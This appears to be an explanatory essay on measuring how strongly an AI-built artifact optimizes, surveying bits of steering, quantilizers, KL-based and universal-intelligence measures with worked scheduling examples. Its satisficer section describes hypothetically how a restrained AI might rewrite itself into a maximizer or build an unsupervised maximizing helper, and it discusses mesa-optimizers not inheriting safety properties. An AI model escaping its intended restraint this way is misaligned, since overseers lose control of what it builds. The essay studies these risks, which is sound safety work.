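# How to measure the optimization power of a system that an AI builds

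## What does it mean for an AI system to build an optimizer?

Optimization power is how strongly a system moves outcomes up a ranking. The ranking can be any ordering of outcomes from worse to better, such as by the number of games won or the minutes a factory loses between jobs. A chess program has a lot of optimization power over chess games and none over the weather. The research group Dovetail writes in its wiki entry *Defining optimization* that optimization power matters because the danger of powerful AI systems comes from their ability to strongly optimize their environment. Dovetail also acknowledges that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and that people mostly feel they know one when they see it.

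Measurement gets harder when one AI system produces another. An AI that writes code can write a search program, and an AI that runs experiments can train a model. The builder is the system that does the producing, and the artifact is what it produces, which a person or a machine can run. An optimizer is a system that, when run, moves outcomes towards the top of some ranking, so an artifact may or may not be one. These definitions allow an artifact to be stronger than its builder, just as a mediocre chess player can write a program that beats every human.

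### Optimized things and optimizers

A lot of optimization can go into an object that does none of its own. The usual example is a bottle cap, which *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018) uses as a counterexample to one definition of optimization. On that definition, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system did not exist or did something random. A bottle cap meets this definition because the water would evaporate or spill without it. But the cap is just a piece of plastic, and the optimizing happened earlier, when somebody searched for a shape that would keep water in.

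Filan also considers his own liver, a complicated object, because one could argue that the cap is too simple to count and is better described as "a rigid object of a certain shape" than in terms of goals. Without his liver he would be dead and earning nothing, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would raise his bank balance much further. It still seems wrong to call the liver an optimizer of his bank balance.

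The test fails in the other direction too, as Filan noticed later in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The name comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments, in which a person acts on her own decision, but a hidden backup would have forced the same act if she had decided otherwise. Similarly, a heating controller might have a spare that switches on the moment the first one fails. The first controller regulates the temperature all winter, but the house would have been just as warm without it.

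These cases matter because most ways of scoring strength need to compare outcomes with a default distribution. This is the set of probabilities that outcomes would have if the system being measured were absent or inactive. A score based on this comparison credits the system with any difference it makes, whether it searched for the result or produced it passively, as a bottle cap does when it keeps water in a bottle.

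Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) discuss the bottle cap in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and define an optimizer by its internal workings. Under their definition, an optimizer searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Two machines could therefore behave identically even though only one is an optimizer. An ordinary image classifier is highly optimized, because a training algorithm searched through possible parameter settings for one that makes few errors, but the classifier itself generally doesn't search when it labels a photograph. A network that predicted the results of several plans and chose the best would be an optimizer. Training such a network involves two optimizers, which the paper calls the base optimizer (the training algorithm) and the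 mesa-optimizer (the trained network).

"Risks from Learned Optimization" warns that the safety properties of a base optimizer may not carry over to the mesa-optimizer it produces. It offers evolution as a loose analogy. Evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced humans, who build computers and sometimes decide not to have children. The paper mostly treats the base optimizer as gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its error, rather than as an intelligent agent that chooses to create another. It adds that some of its points also apply when the base optimizer is such an agent, as it is when an AI builds an optimizer.

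Filan wanted to define an optimizer by its internals because he hoped people could then read an algorithm's source code and decide whether it optimizes without running it. A large part of the point is to avoid running optimizers. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition.

A system can also get strong results without internal search. A trained chess network can pick a good move directly from learned patterns, without comparing lines of play at the time. In this process, called amortised optimisation, the search happens during training and the network later reuses the results. A measure that required search at the moment of choice would rate the network's strength at zero even if it kept winning, which is hard to defend. This is the reason to use the broad sense of "optimizer" given above, which depends on what happens when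 a system runs and treats the mechanism as a separate question. *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* draws a similar distinction between behaviour that selection has shaped to achieve an outcome, such as bacteria developing antibiotic resistance, and behaviour that predictions guide. It treats many real systems as a mix of the two.

The broad sense requires only "some ranking", so one can put whatever path a system followed at the top of the ranking and find perfect optimization anywhere. *Introduction to optimization*, a draft that treats agents as one type of optimizer, acknowledges this problem in its own framework. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about the bottle cap, which counts as a perfect optimizer if the ranking puts behaving like a bottle cap at the top. Anyone measuring optimization therefore has to fix the ranking before looking at the outcome.

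The cap still has some claim to be optimizing for water in the bottle. A reply to Filan's post suggests comparing it with an imaginary superintelligent cap that has manufacturing arms and is dedicated to staying on its bottle. The ordinary cap also stays on, but only until somebody twists it. The two caps differ in how many circumstances, including hostile ones, they can cope with.

Alex Flint's 2020 definition makes this resistance to disturbance central. An optimizing system, in Flint's account, tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess with another number halfway through, the program still arrives at the same answer. Billiard balls don't meet the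 definition, because nudging one changes where they come to rest. A bottle cap doesn't either, because it does not put spilled water back. The property comes in degrees. A ball rolling into a valley can withstand a few disturbances, and a ball with a robot that lifts it over obstacles can withstand many more. Flint also asks how retargetable a system is, meaning whether a tiny change would send it to a different target, as when altering a few memory cells makes a robot carry a vase to another room. The definition fits less well with a solver that finds its answer in one algebraic step, because there are no intermediate steps to disturb. It also applies to the whole system, including the thing being optimized, whereas a person who wants to score an artifact is asking only about the part that the builder added.

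### Satisficers that build maximizers

The worry about artifacts grew out of attempts to design AI systems that do not try too hard. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is. A maximizer takes the action with the highest expected utility, however extreme. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a fixed threshold. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose threshold is 9. A plan with a 90% chance of producing ten paperclips and a 10% chance of producing none has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent can accept it.

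Unfortunately, turning into a maximizer can also pass the threshold. With U for utility and E for expectation, Armstrong's inequality is

E(U, if some agent maximizes U) ≥ E(U, if some agent satisfices U)

because a maximizer takes the best action at every decision, while a satisficer sometimes settles for less. Suppose a satisficer has a complicated plan that would get it to 9. It could instead rewrite itself as a maximizer and leave the plan to the maximizer. For an agent that can easily modify itself, that may well be the simpler route. (Armstrong sets aside situations in which other agents punish it for being a maximizer.)

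"Want" is too strong a word for this, though, because a satisficer can accept maximizing without preferring it. *Agents that don't become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2017) traces the effect to the difference between > and ≥. A maximizer prefers plan A to plan B if A's expected utility is greater. A satisficer may choose A if A does at least as well as B at meeting the threshold. Maximizing is therefore always compatible with satisficing, but not the reverse. Several commenters on the 2011 post objected that a satisficer already over its threshold has no reason to change.

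One commenter replied with an example based on a game show. The agent, with its threshold of 9, gets 8 paperclips if it loses a coin toss. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and if it turns those down it gets 10. A satisficer would take the 9, so before the toss it expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below the threshold. A maximizer would hold out for the 10, so it expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. The agent can therefore reach its threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. The case is contrived, as its inventor said, and an agent that could settle its whole strategy in advance would hold out for the 10 without rewriting anything. But the weaker general claim still holds that nothing in a satisficer's criterion rules out a maximizer, which is a problem for anyone who chose a satisficer for its restraint.

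Armstrong's post is about an agent rewriting itself, but one commenter extends the problem to artifacts. A satisficer could leave its own code alone and build a maximizing helper to gather resources, and the helper may carry on unsupervised after the satisficer has what it needed. Another commenter points out that the helper need not be a maximizer, since a paperclip-making machine that copies itself would be far from a maximizer and still very dangerous. A ban on building maximizers would therefore be too narrow. The ban would have to be based on how strongly the helper optimizes.

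Armstrong's *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017) describes an agent that keeps its expected utility between a floor and a ceiling. Such an agent will generally not turn itself into a maximizer, because a maximizer might overshoot the ceiling. But with some values it will. If the agent must choose between two options whose utilities are random draws between 0 and 1, always taking the better one yields 2/3 on average, so an agent with a narrow band around 2/3 ends up maximizing. Armstrong treats this as an accident of the chosen values and presents the design as a curiosity with no direct use.

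### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a more promising kind of restraint, the quantilizer, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). It starts from a base distribution, a trusted set of probabilities over actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each one. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) defines a q-quantilizer as a system that returns a random action from the top fraction q of the base distribution, with actions sorted by expected utility. If the base distribution holds ten equally likely actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes the best one. With q = 0.2 it picks at random between the best two, and with q = 1 it imitates the base distribution. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, and the hope is that this limit makes the system safer.

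MIRI raised the same worry about quantilizers, since a satisficing agent might build a maximizer. It answered that a quantilizer can potentially avoid this if its base distribution assigns very low probability to handing a decision over to a maximizer. The quantilizer will then avoid doing so even where the maximizer would get a better result. This answer depends entirely on the base distribution, and one copied from the habits of programmers would hardly make using an optimizer so improbable, because people who need a good schedule often write or download a solver.

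*Mild optimization*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, describes what a solution would need. Its example is an AI that is asked to paint one car pink, and should do that and then stop. Building a second AI that optimizes hard should not count as a mild way to get the car painted, even if building it takes the first AI little effort. The optimization power of anything the first AI creates, on purpose or as a side effect, should count towards the first AI's own measured power. This requires a way to measure that power, and a rule against building stronger optimizers is useless without a way to tell when an AI has built one. The boundary is blurry at the low end, where even a thermostat holds one part of the world at a chosen temperature.

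### One request, three possible artifacts

An invented example will help compare the possible measures. A builder is asked to order eight jobs on a machine to minimize the time lost switching between jobs. There are 8! = 40,320 possible orderings, ranked from the most time lost to the least. The builder could reasonably deliver any of the following.

The Table stores the best ordering for one known job list. The builder may have checked all 40,320 orderings to find it, but the Table only reads out the result and has no answer for any other list. Of the systems the builder could deliver, it is the most like a bottle cap, which is a product of optimization but does not optimize anything itself.

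The Sampler takes any job list, tries n random orderings and keeps the best. It needs only a few lines of code, but it does search, if crudely. It also closely resembles a quantilizer. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes drawing many samples from a base distribution and returning the best one as a naive way to build a quantilizer, and n samples correspond roughly to q = 1/n. The Sampler's base distribution is a random shuffle of the jobs.

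The Learner is a short program that trains a model for any objective it is given, provided it has suitable data and enough computing power. Given the switching times, it trains a scheduler, but it can also train models for objectives its builder never thought of. In Flint's terms, it is about as retargetable as an artifact can be. The models it trains may exert a great deal of optimization, even if very little went into the Learner's few pages of code.

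All of them could print the same schedule for the original job list, though the Sampler would need a large n or some luck. A customer who saw only that schedule could not tell which of them had produced it.

A process score measures how the artifact was built, based on the steps, code, decisions, cost or computing power involved. An artifact score measures what the finished artifact can do when somebody runs it. For the Table, the 40,320 orderings that the builder checked belong to the process score, and the quality of the schedule belongs to the artifact score.

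There are several artifact scores. One counts bits of steering, which measure how improbable an outcome as good as the system's would be under the default distribution. Another combines performance on many tasks into a single number to capture generality, the range of tasks and environments over which a system stays effective. Benchmark results come from a fixed set of test problems and depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing power that testers use to bring out what a system can do. Search power is how well a system finds good options among many, and how this grows with computing power. Goal-directedness is how far the pursuit of a goal explains a system's behaviour, or how far the system uses its abilities for that goal.

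## How many bits of steering does an artifact exert?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, proposed the best-known measure of optimization power in 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. To apply it, take every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one the system achieved, and add up the probabilities of those outcomes under the default distribution. The smaller the total, the smaller the target the system hit. Targets can be extremely small. Somebody shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Yudkowsky therefore takes a logarithm. With p for the default distribution, the optimization power of an outcome x is

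OP(x) = −log₂ [sum of p(y) over all outcomes y ranked at least as high as x]

and the unit is the bit. Each extra bit halves the target. An outcome at the edge of the top half scores one bit, one at the edge of the top quarter scores two, and a one-in-a-million outcome scores 19.9.

This formula scores a single outcome, but an artifact may produce a different outcome each time it runs. The simplest extension is to score each outcome and take the average. A single run is weak evidence, because chance alone reaches ten bits or more about once in 1,024 tries. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that if every optimizer anyone might have built would reach at least 100 bits, then a ten-bit outcome is evidence that no optimizer was at work, even though the outcome is improbable by default. Yudkowsky also mentions scoring a plan instead of an outcome, by how unlikely a random plan is to have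 such a high expected utility. Vanessa Kosoy's measure of intelligence scores whole policies in a similar way.

### Scores for the Table and the Sampler

In the scheduling example, suppose the default is a random ordering of the eight jobs, with all 40,320 orderings equally likely, and no two orderings lose the same amount of time. The Table prints the best ordering for its own job list. Only one ordering in 40,320 is that good, so the Table scores log₂ 40,320, or about 15.3 bits, which is the highest possible score on this task.

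A careless customer could still use the Table for a different list of eight jobs by numbering them from 1 to 8 and running them in the stored order. If the new switching times are unrelated to the old ones, the stored order is no better than a random one, and the Table averages about 1.4 bits.

A random ordering scores above zero on average. Half of all random orderings land in the top half and earn at least one bit, a quarter earn at least two, and an eighth earn at least three, while none score below zero to offset these gains. For a long ranking, the average is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits. Anyone who wants zero to mean "no better than the default" can subtract this amount.

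The Sampler's average score after n draws is H_n / ln 2 bits, where H_n is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. With n = 1, the average is 1.44 bits, the same as for a random ordering. With n = 1,000, H_n is about 7.49 and the average is about 10.8 bits. The formula treats the ranking as continuous, and an exact count over 40,320 orderings gives about 10.7. The score is the same for any job list because the calculation doesn't use the switching times.

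Doubling n adds about ln 2 to H_n, so the Sampler gains about one bit each time it doubles its number of draws. The gains shrink near the ceiling of 15.3 bits. With 40,320 draws, the same as the number of orderings, the Sampler would average about 14.8 bits. It would still miss the best ordering about 37% of the time, because some draws are repeats. Real search programs can gain from extra computing power at quite different rates.

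The Table exerts about 4.5 more bits of steering than the Sampler on one list, and more than nine fewer on every other list. Which artifact is stronger therefore depends on which lists the factory will have to schedule.

Bits also add up across independent tasks. A system that hits a target covering a quarter of the possibilities in one task and an eighth in another has hit 1/32 of the combined possibilities, for a score of 2 + 3 = 5 bits. If the factory gets a fresh list every day, the Sampler will exert about 1,080 bits in 100 days. It seems strange to call a few lines of code a stronger optimizer just because they ran for longer, so comparisons between artifacts should use bits per task.

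Yudkowsky makes a related point about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers had to write the program only once, but the program has to optimize every game separately. When a program that solves many problems is obvious, people tend to be no more impressed by all its solutions together than by the writing of the program. That reaction amounts to a process score, under which the Sampler is worth a few minutes of a programmer's time, however many schedules it improves.

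### The ranking, the default and the boundary

Calculating a score requires choosing a ranking of outcomes, a default distribution, and a boundary between the system and everything else.

For the Table and the Sampler, the ranking comes from the customer's request. The Learner has no ranking, and therefore no score in bits, until somebody gives it an objective. If it trains a scheduler and a chess model, each can have a separate score for its own task.

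When nobody knows what a system is aiming at, inferring its preference ranking from the results would make anything look like a perfect optimizer, as with the bottle cap. Yudkowsky guards against this by counting the length of the description. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the total message needed to describe what happens. It doesn't for 30 random-looking coin flips, because describing the supposed goal takes as long as listing the flips.

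The default distribution causes more trouble. Suppose a program has to print a whole number, with lower numbers ranking higher, and it prints 0. If the output can have up to ten digits and all numbers are equally likely by default, the program scores about 33 bits. If the output can have up to twenty digits, it scores about 66 bits for the same trivial answer.

The Table's 15.3 bits are just as fragile. A factory without the Table would probably leave the schedule to a foreman. Suppose the foreman always picks from the best 1% of orderings, each with equal probability. The Table now scores log₂ 403, or about 8.7 bits, for the same schedule, and the Sampler drops from 10.8 bits to about 4.2. Both lose about 6.6 bits, so the gap between them is still about 4.5. A change of default can therefore alter the absolute figures while leaving the differences between artifacts the same. But if the foreman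 finds the best ordering every time, the Table and every other artifact score zero, and the measure no longer distinguishes them.

It is also unclear whether "absent or inactive" should mean that the artifact is switched off or that its output is replaced with random noise. Comparing against noise helps separate good choices from physical power. For example, a prisoner has few options, but one can still compare the prisoner's choices with random behaviour in the same cell. But noise can be destructive. A parked car does no harm, while a car with random control inputs soon hits something, so any driver who stays on the road looks like a powerful optimizer when measured against noise.

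Even if a default distribution describes somebody's beliefs, those beliefs are about the world without the artifact, so a person who can predict exactly what the artifact will do can still credit it with bits of steering. Suppose an untidy room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without a tidying robot. A robot that tidies the room then scores log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, no matter how sure its owner was that it would succeed. A tester can also observe the world without the robot instead of imagining it, by setting up the same untidy room twice and leaving the robot out once. Artifacts suit this kind of experiment much better than people or natural selection do, because a tester can run an artifact many times from the same starting point.

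The boundary between the artifact and its environment matters because the environment may account for the measured steering. If one button brings about the best possible world by your own ranking and another gets you a taco, pressing the first scores vastly more bits, even though both are equally easy to press.

The natural reply is to include the buttons in the default distribution. If the buttons already exist, pressing one at random produces the best world half the time, so choosing the right one is worth one bit. The remaining bits should be credited to whoever built the button. This seems right, but it leaves most of the difficulty unsolved. A taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, for example, and anyone who can write down a default distribution that reflects this has already worked out how hard the task is.

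An artifact may rely on an optimizer outside its own code. Suppose the builder delivers ten lines of code that send the job list to a commercial solver over the internet and print the reply. This artifact scores 15.3 bits on any list if the boundary includes the solver, and zero if the boundary excludes it and the factory would have used the same solver by default. Both figures are correct, but the solver belongs inside the boundary if the question is what will happen when somebody runs the code with internet access.

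### Rare solutions and good solutions

Armstrong objected in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. Suppose an AI produces a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Armstrong doesn't think we should fear such an AI.

Several people replied that the measure ought to behave this way. If a far rarer solution is barely better, then little improvement was possible in that direction. One commenter supposes that all solutions have values between 0 and 1 and that half of them are worth at least 0.99. The first bit of optimization then gets you to at least 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. The gain is small because almost anybody can do nearly as well as possible on this problem, not because the AI is weak. Another commenter notes that a ranking alone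 doesn't define "a tiny bit better." An investor who wants dollars and one who wants the logarithm of dollars will rank final bank balances in the same order, but they will disagree about how much better each balance is than the one below it.

These replies defend bits as a measure of rarity, but they don't help someone who wants to know what an artifact will do to the world. Armstrong's complaint still stands for that purpose. If the Table's schedule loses 41 minutes and the Sampler's loses 42, the gap of 4.5 bits amounts to one minute, so the factory needs to know both the bits and the minutes.

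Bits are also a poor guide to how sophisticated an artifact is. A commenter on Armstrong's post compares two problems. The first is to find the number that gives a required total when added to a known number, which takes only subtraction. The second is to find true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula that give the whole formula a required value, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every such formula. We can choose the sizes of the problems so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either one. A basic calculator would then score as many bits as a machine that could solve any logical formula, even though the machine would be far more powerful.

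The score also leaves out the resources a search uses. Another critic objected that exhaustive search, which tries every possibility, gets the highest possible score if it has unlimited time. The reply was that time limits already affect the score through the outcome, since an AI that is still working through the possibilities when somebody smashes it a year from now has achieved nothing. This reply works if the score belongs to a particular combination of code, hardware and available power, but not if it belongs to an algorithm in the abstract, because ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it would get different scores. The Sampler's score of 10.8 bits is therefore incomplete without the number of draws, which was 1,000.

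*What is optimization power, formally?*, a 2014 discussion, makes the broader complaint that none of this refers to computational complexity, the well-developed theory of how much computation different problems require. One critic of the measure concluded there that optimization power is a good informal concept, better than "intelligence", as long as nobody takes it too literally.

### Six requirements that lead back to expected utility

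An obvious repair is to replace the ranking with a utility function, which also records how much better one outcome is than another. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried this in *Optimisation Measures* (2023). They hoped for a theory of optimization comparable to Claude Shannon's theory of information, but found evidence against basing such a theory on utility functions.

Their setup compares the default distribution p with the distribution that results from an action, given a utility function u. They list six formal requirements for a score:

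1. **Continuity.** A tiny change in either distribution or in the utilities changes the score only slightly.
2. **Invariance under positive scaling.** Multiplying every utility by the same positive number makes no difference.
3. **Invariance under translation.** Adding the same constant to every utility makes no difference.
4. **Zero for unchanged expected utility.** An action that leaves expected utility where it was scores nothing.
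5. **Strict monotonicity.** An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. **Convex-linearity.** If a coin toss decides between two actions, the score is the average of their two scores, and likewise for uneven odds.

The two invariance requirements are there because utilities, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, have no natural unit or zero point. The score is also meant to be "interesting and not weird", which the paper doesn't define formally.

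Yudkowsky's measure satisfies convex-linearity and the two invariance requirements, but fails the other three requirements. In the paper's example of how it breaks strict monotonicity, three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. A cautious action always gets the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3. A gamble gets the best or the worst outcome with equal probability, so its expected utility is 2. The cautious action scores log₂ (3/2), or about 0.58 bits, while the gamble scores an average of half of log₂ 3, or about 0.79 bits. An artifact can therefore raise its score by taking gambles that lower its expected utility.

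It turns out that a score meeting all six requirements has to take the form

score = (expected utility under the action − expected utility under the default) / s

where s is a positive scale factor that can depend on the default and the utility function but not on the action. The argument is short. Convex-linearity means that the score of an action is an average of scores for individual outcomes. Strict monotonicity means that these averages must put actions in the same order as expected utility does. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the outcome scores must then be the original utilities, apart from a change of scale and an added constant. The fourth requirement fixes the constant. All that remains is s, which could be, for instance, the difference in utility between two chosen reference outcomes.

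This is just the gain in expected utility in different units, which requires no new theory. The result doesn't quite rule out an interesting measure, because someone might find a clever choice of s. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call the result moderately strong evidence that no measure can meet all six requirements and still be interesting.

Scott Garrabrant suggested a solution that gives up convex-linearity. It starts with a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of any goal. The amount of optimization is then the smallest disturbance that would have produced a result at least as good. If an action greatly disturbs the world for a small improvement, only the small disturbance that would have been enough counts as optimization.

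For the disturbance, the proposal uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence between the default p and another distribution p′ is

D(p‖p′) = sum over all outcomes of p(x) log₂ [p(x) / p′(x)]

and it is zero when the two are identical. Garrabrant's score is the smallest D(p‖p′) over all distributions p′ whose expected utility is at least as high as the one the action achieved. If the action makes things worse, a second term counts the smallest disturbance that would bring them back to the default level, with a minus sign.

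This score isn't linear in the probability of a good outcome. Suppose there are two outcomes, and the good one has a 50% chance by default. An artifact that raises this to 90% scores about 0.74 bits. One that raises it to 70%, halfway there, scores about 0.13 bits, whereas a linear measure would give it 0.37. The second 20 percentage points add more bits than the first 20, which matches the intuition that certainty is hard to get.

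The score satisfies the other five requirements, but it can be infinite for a perfect artifact, because D(p‖p′) is infinite when p′ rules out something that p allows. The Table always gets the best schedule for its own list, so its score there is infinite. Swapping the two distributions gives the familiar log₂ 40,320, or 15.3 bits.

In 2012, Alex Altair suggested a measure based on how expected utility changes over time. He wanted its sign to match the direction of the change, and constant optimization power to produce exponential growth in expected utility. In the two-distribution setup, his measure becomes the gain in expected utility divided by the absolute value of the default expected utility. This measure is not invariant under translation. A rise from 10 to 15 scores 0.5, but if you add 90 to every utility, the rise is from 100 to 105 and scores 0.05.

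One attempt to build utilities into Yudkowsky's measure has a similar weakness. It measures every utility from the worst outcome, and the score is −log₂ of the share of the default total that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With the utilities 0, 3 and 4 from the gambling example, the best outcome scores log₂ (7/4), or about 0.81 bits. Adding an outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening raises the score to about 1.58 bits, although nothing about the artifact or its surroundings has changed.

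One could also reject some of the requirements. A commenter supposes that the goal is to maximize income, and compares taking a menial job with robbing somebody at gunpoint and getting away with it. The job pays more, so strict monotonicity gives it the higher score, but it isn't obvious that the robbery takes less optimization power. The authors reply that one may want to credit only useful optimization, and that a robbery that brings in little money is not very impressive even if it is hard to pull off. They accept that the other view is reasonable. For judging a possibly dangerous artifact, the commenter's view seems better, since it is worth knowing that a system can pull off robberies even if they bring in little money.

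### Utility as description length

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) turns utilities into bits another way, by treating optimization as making the world easier to describe in a particular code. Efficient codes give short strings to common things. Morse code, for example, uses one symbol for "e" and four for "q". Wentworth chooses a code that gives short strings to the states the optimizer prefers. Building a house from a pile of lumber then shortens the description of the world, if the code gives houses shorter strings than piles of lumber.

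Suppose each state x has a probability proportional to 2^(αu(x)), where u is the utility function and α is any positive number. The best code for these probabilities describes x in c − αu(x) bits, where c is a constant. Raising utility by one unit therefore shortens the description by α bits, so maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the expected length of the description.

The equivalence is exact, but it doesn't determine α. Wentworth points out that every utility function corresponds to a family of codes, one for each value of α, and that they all lead to the same behaviour. If utility is minutes saved, a schedule that saves five minutes counts as five bits with α = 1 and half a bit with α = 0.1. The size of these bits is therefore arbitrary, like the unit of utility.

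In the comments, Wentworth argued that compression gives a meaningful measure of how large a change is. He was answering a reader who imagined 2¹⁰⁰ possible states of the world and a person who likes three quarters of them. Satisfying that person shrinks the space only from 100 bits to 99.58, however strongly they feel about it. Wentworth thought the small reduction was right, because a large target is easy to hit.

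The reader replied with cases where the size of the target doesn't match the difficulty of hitting it. Typing 100 digits of your choice picks out one possibility in 10¹⁰⁰, which is about 332 bits. Moving your net worth to the top of a range from zero to a trillion dollars, counted in whole dollars, is only about 40 bits, yet most people would find the typing easier. The reader also described a ten-by-ten wall of cubby-holes and ten heavy rocks. If the rocks are interchangeable, filling the bottom row, the left column or the top row takes about 44 bits each, but the top row takes much more lifting.

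Wentworth answered that lifting uses energy, which is limited and could have improved something else, so a proper account would have to include the rest of the world. That may be right in principle, but in practice anyone scoring an artifact would have to include nearly everything in the measurement.

### A power setting for an optimizer

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) treats optimization power as an input, to study what happens to human values as an agent optimizes ever harder for a slightly wrong goal. An optimizer here takes a power k ≥ 0, a function g that gives each state a value, and a starting distribution p, and it returns a new distribution. It must meet four conditions. When k = 0, it returns p unchanged. As k rises, the expected value of g never falls. As k goes to infinity, the probability concentrates on states where g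 is near its maximum, and the expected value of g approaches its maximum. The last two conditions are equivalent when g is bounded.

Their main example is the Boltzmann optimizer, whose formula comes from statistical physics. It multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(kg(x)), then rescales the results to add up to one. The table below uses four states, A to D, that are equally likely at first and have values 0, 1, 2 and 3. The last column gives the average score on Yudkowsky's measure, with the starting distribution as the default.

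| k | A | B | C | D | Expected value | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.50 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 3.2% | 8.7% | 23.7% | 64.4% | 2.49 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.5% | 2.84 | 1.85 |
| 10 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | 3.00 | 2.00 |

A higher k means a stronger optimizer within this family, but not necessarily between families. Cross and colleagues give a second example, an optimizer that puts all the probability on a best state whenever k is above zero, so at k = 0.001 it beats the Boltzmann optimizer at k = 10. Even for the Boltzmann optimizer, k depends on the units of g, because doubling all the values of g and halving k leaves the probabilities unchanged.

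The Sampler fits the definition too, if k stands for the number of draws beyond the first, rounded down to a whole number. With no extra draws it returns the starting distribution, and with more draws it concentrates on the best orderings. But k could also be the logarithm of the number of draws, and nothing in the definition favors either choice. This doesn't matter for the paper's results, which concern what happens as k goes to infinity, but it means that two artifacts with known values of k may still be impossible to rank.

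We have to compare them by their outcomes. On the four states in the table, a sampler that draws three times averages about 1.50 bits and one that draws four times averages about 1.65, so the Boltzmann optimizer at k = 1 falls between the two.

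## Can strength across many tasks be put in one number?

The Table scores 15.3 bits on its own job list and does no better than a random shuffle on any other. You can't tell this from a score on one task, and an artifact may encounter many tasks that neither its builder nor its owner thought to test. Generality also matters for safety, because an artifact strong at most things could do harm in places nobody was watching, while one strong only at scheduling can do little harm outside the factory.

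The obvious approach is to score the artifact on every task and take a weighted average. The main difficulty is choosing the weights.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known general measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) to formalize the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but an environment can give reward for anything, such as winning at chess or finding a good schedule. The total reward from any environment is at most 1.

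Write V(π, μ) for the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. The universal intelligence of π is

Υ(π) = sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) over all computable environments μ

where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

Environments can't all get equal weight because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation of the data. On an intelligence test, the expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits these numbers and continues with 58. Weighting by simplicity rewards agents that assume simple patterns will continue, even though they sometimes don't. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner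 points to twenty $10 notes in turn, and the player gets each note by answering "yes". By the 13th note, "yes" is clearly the intelligent answer, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who gives it, so a player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is somewhat persuasive for artifacts. Simplicity is a reasonable guide to what an agent should expect when it knows nothing, but a factory or a government knows a lot about where an artifact will run.

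A specialist scores badly under this measure. Deep Blue is superb at chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic agent that keeps a table of which actions have worked well and usually repeats the best one. This ranking is sensible for a measure of general intelligence but less so for a measure of danger, because an artifact that could only break into computer networks would get a very low score for the same reason.

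The weights can also determine which of two artifacts scores higher. Suppose there are only two environments, one with job list A and one with job list B, and the reward is the share of all orderings that a schedule beats. The Table was built for list A, so it scores almost 1 on A and averages ½ on B. A Sampler with three draws averages ¾ on both. In the table below, the simpler list has a two-bit program, and so a weight of ¼, while the other has a three-bit program, and so a weight of ⅛.

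| Artifact | List A is simpler | List B is simpler |
|---|---|---|
| Table | ¼ × 1 + ⅛ × ½ = 0.313 | ⅛ × 1 + ¼ × ½ = 0.250 |
| Sampler, three draws | ¼ × ¾ + ⅛ × ¾ = 0.281 | ⅛ × ¾ + ¼ × ¾ = 0.281 |

The Table wins if its own list is simpler and loses if the other list is, although neither artifact has changed. Real programs would be far longer than this, but only the difference in length affects the ranking. With 1,000 draws, the Sampler averages 0.999 on each list, and the Table then wins only if list A's program is at least nine bits shorter than the other list's.

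### The choice of reference machine

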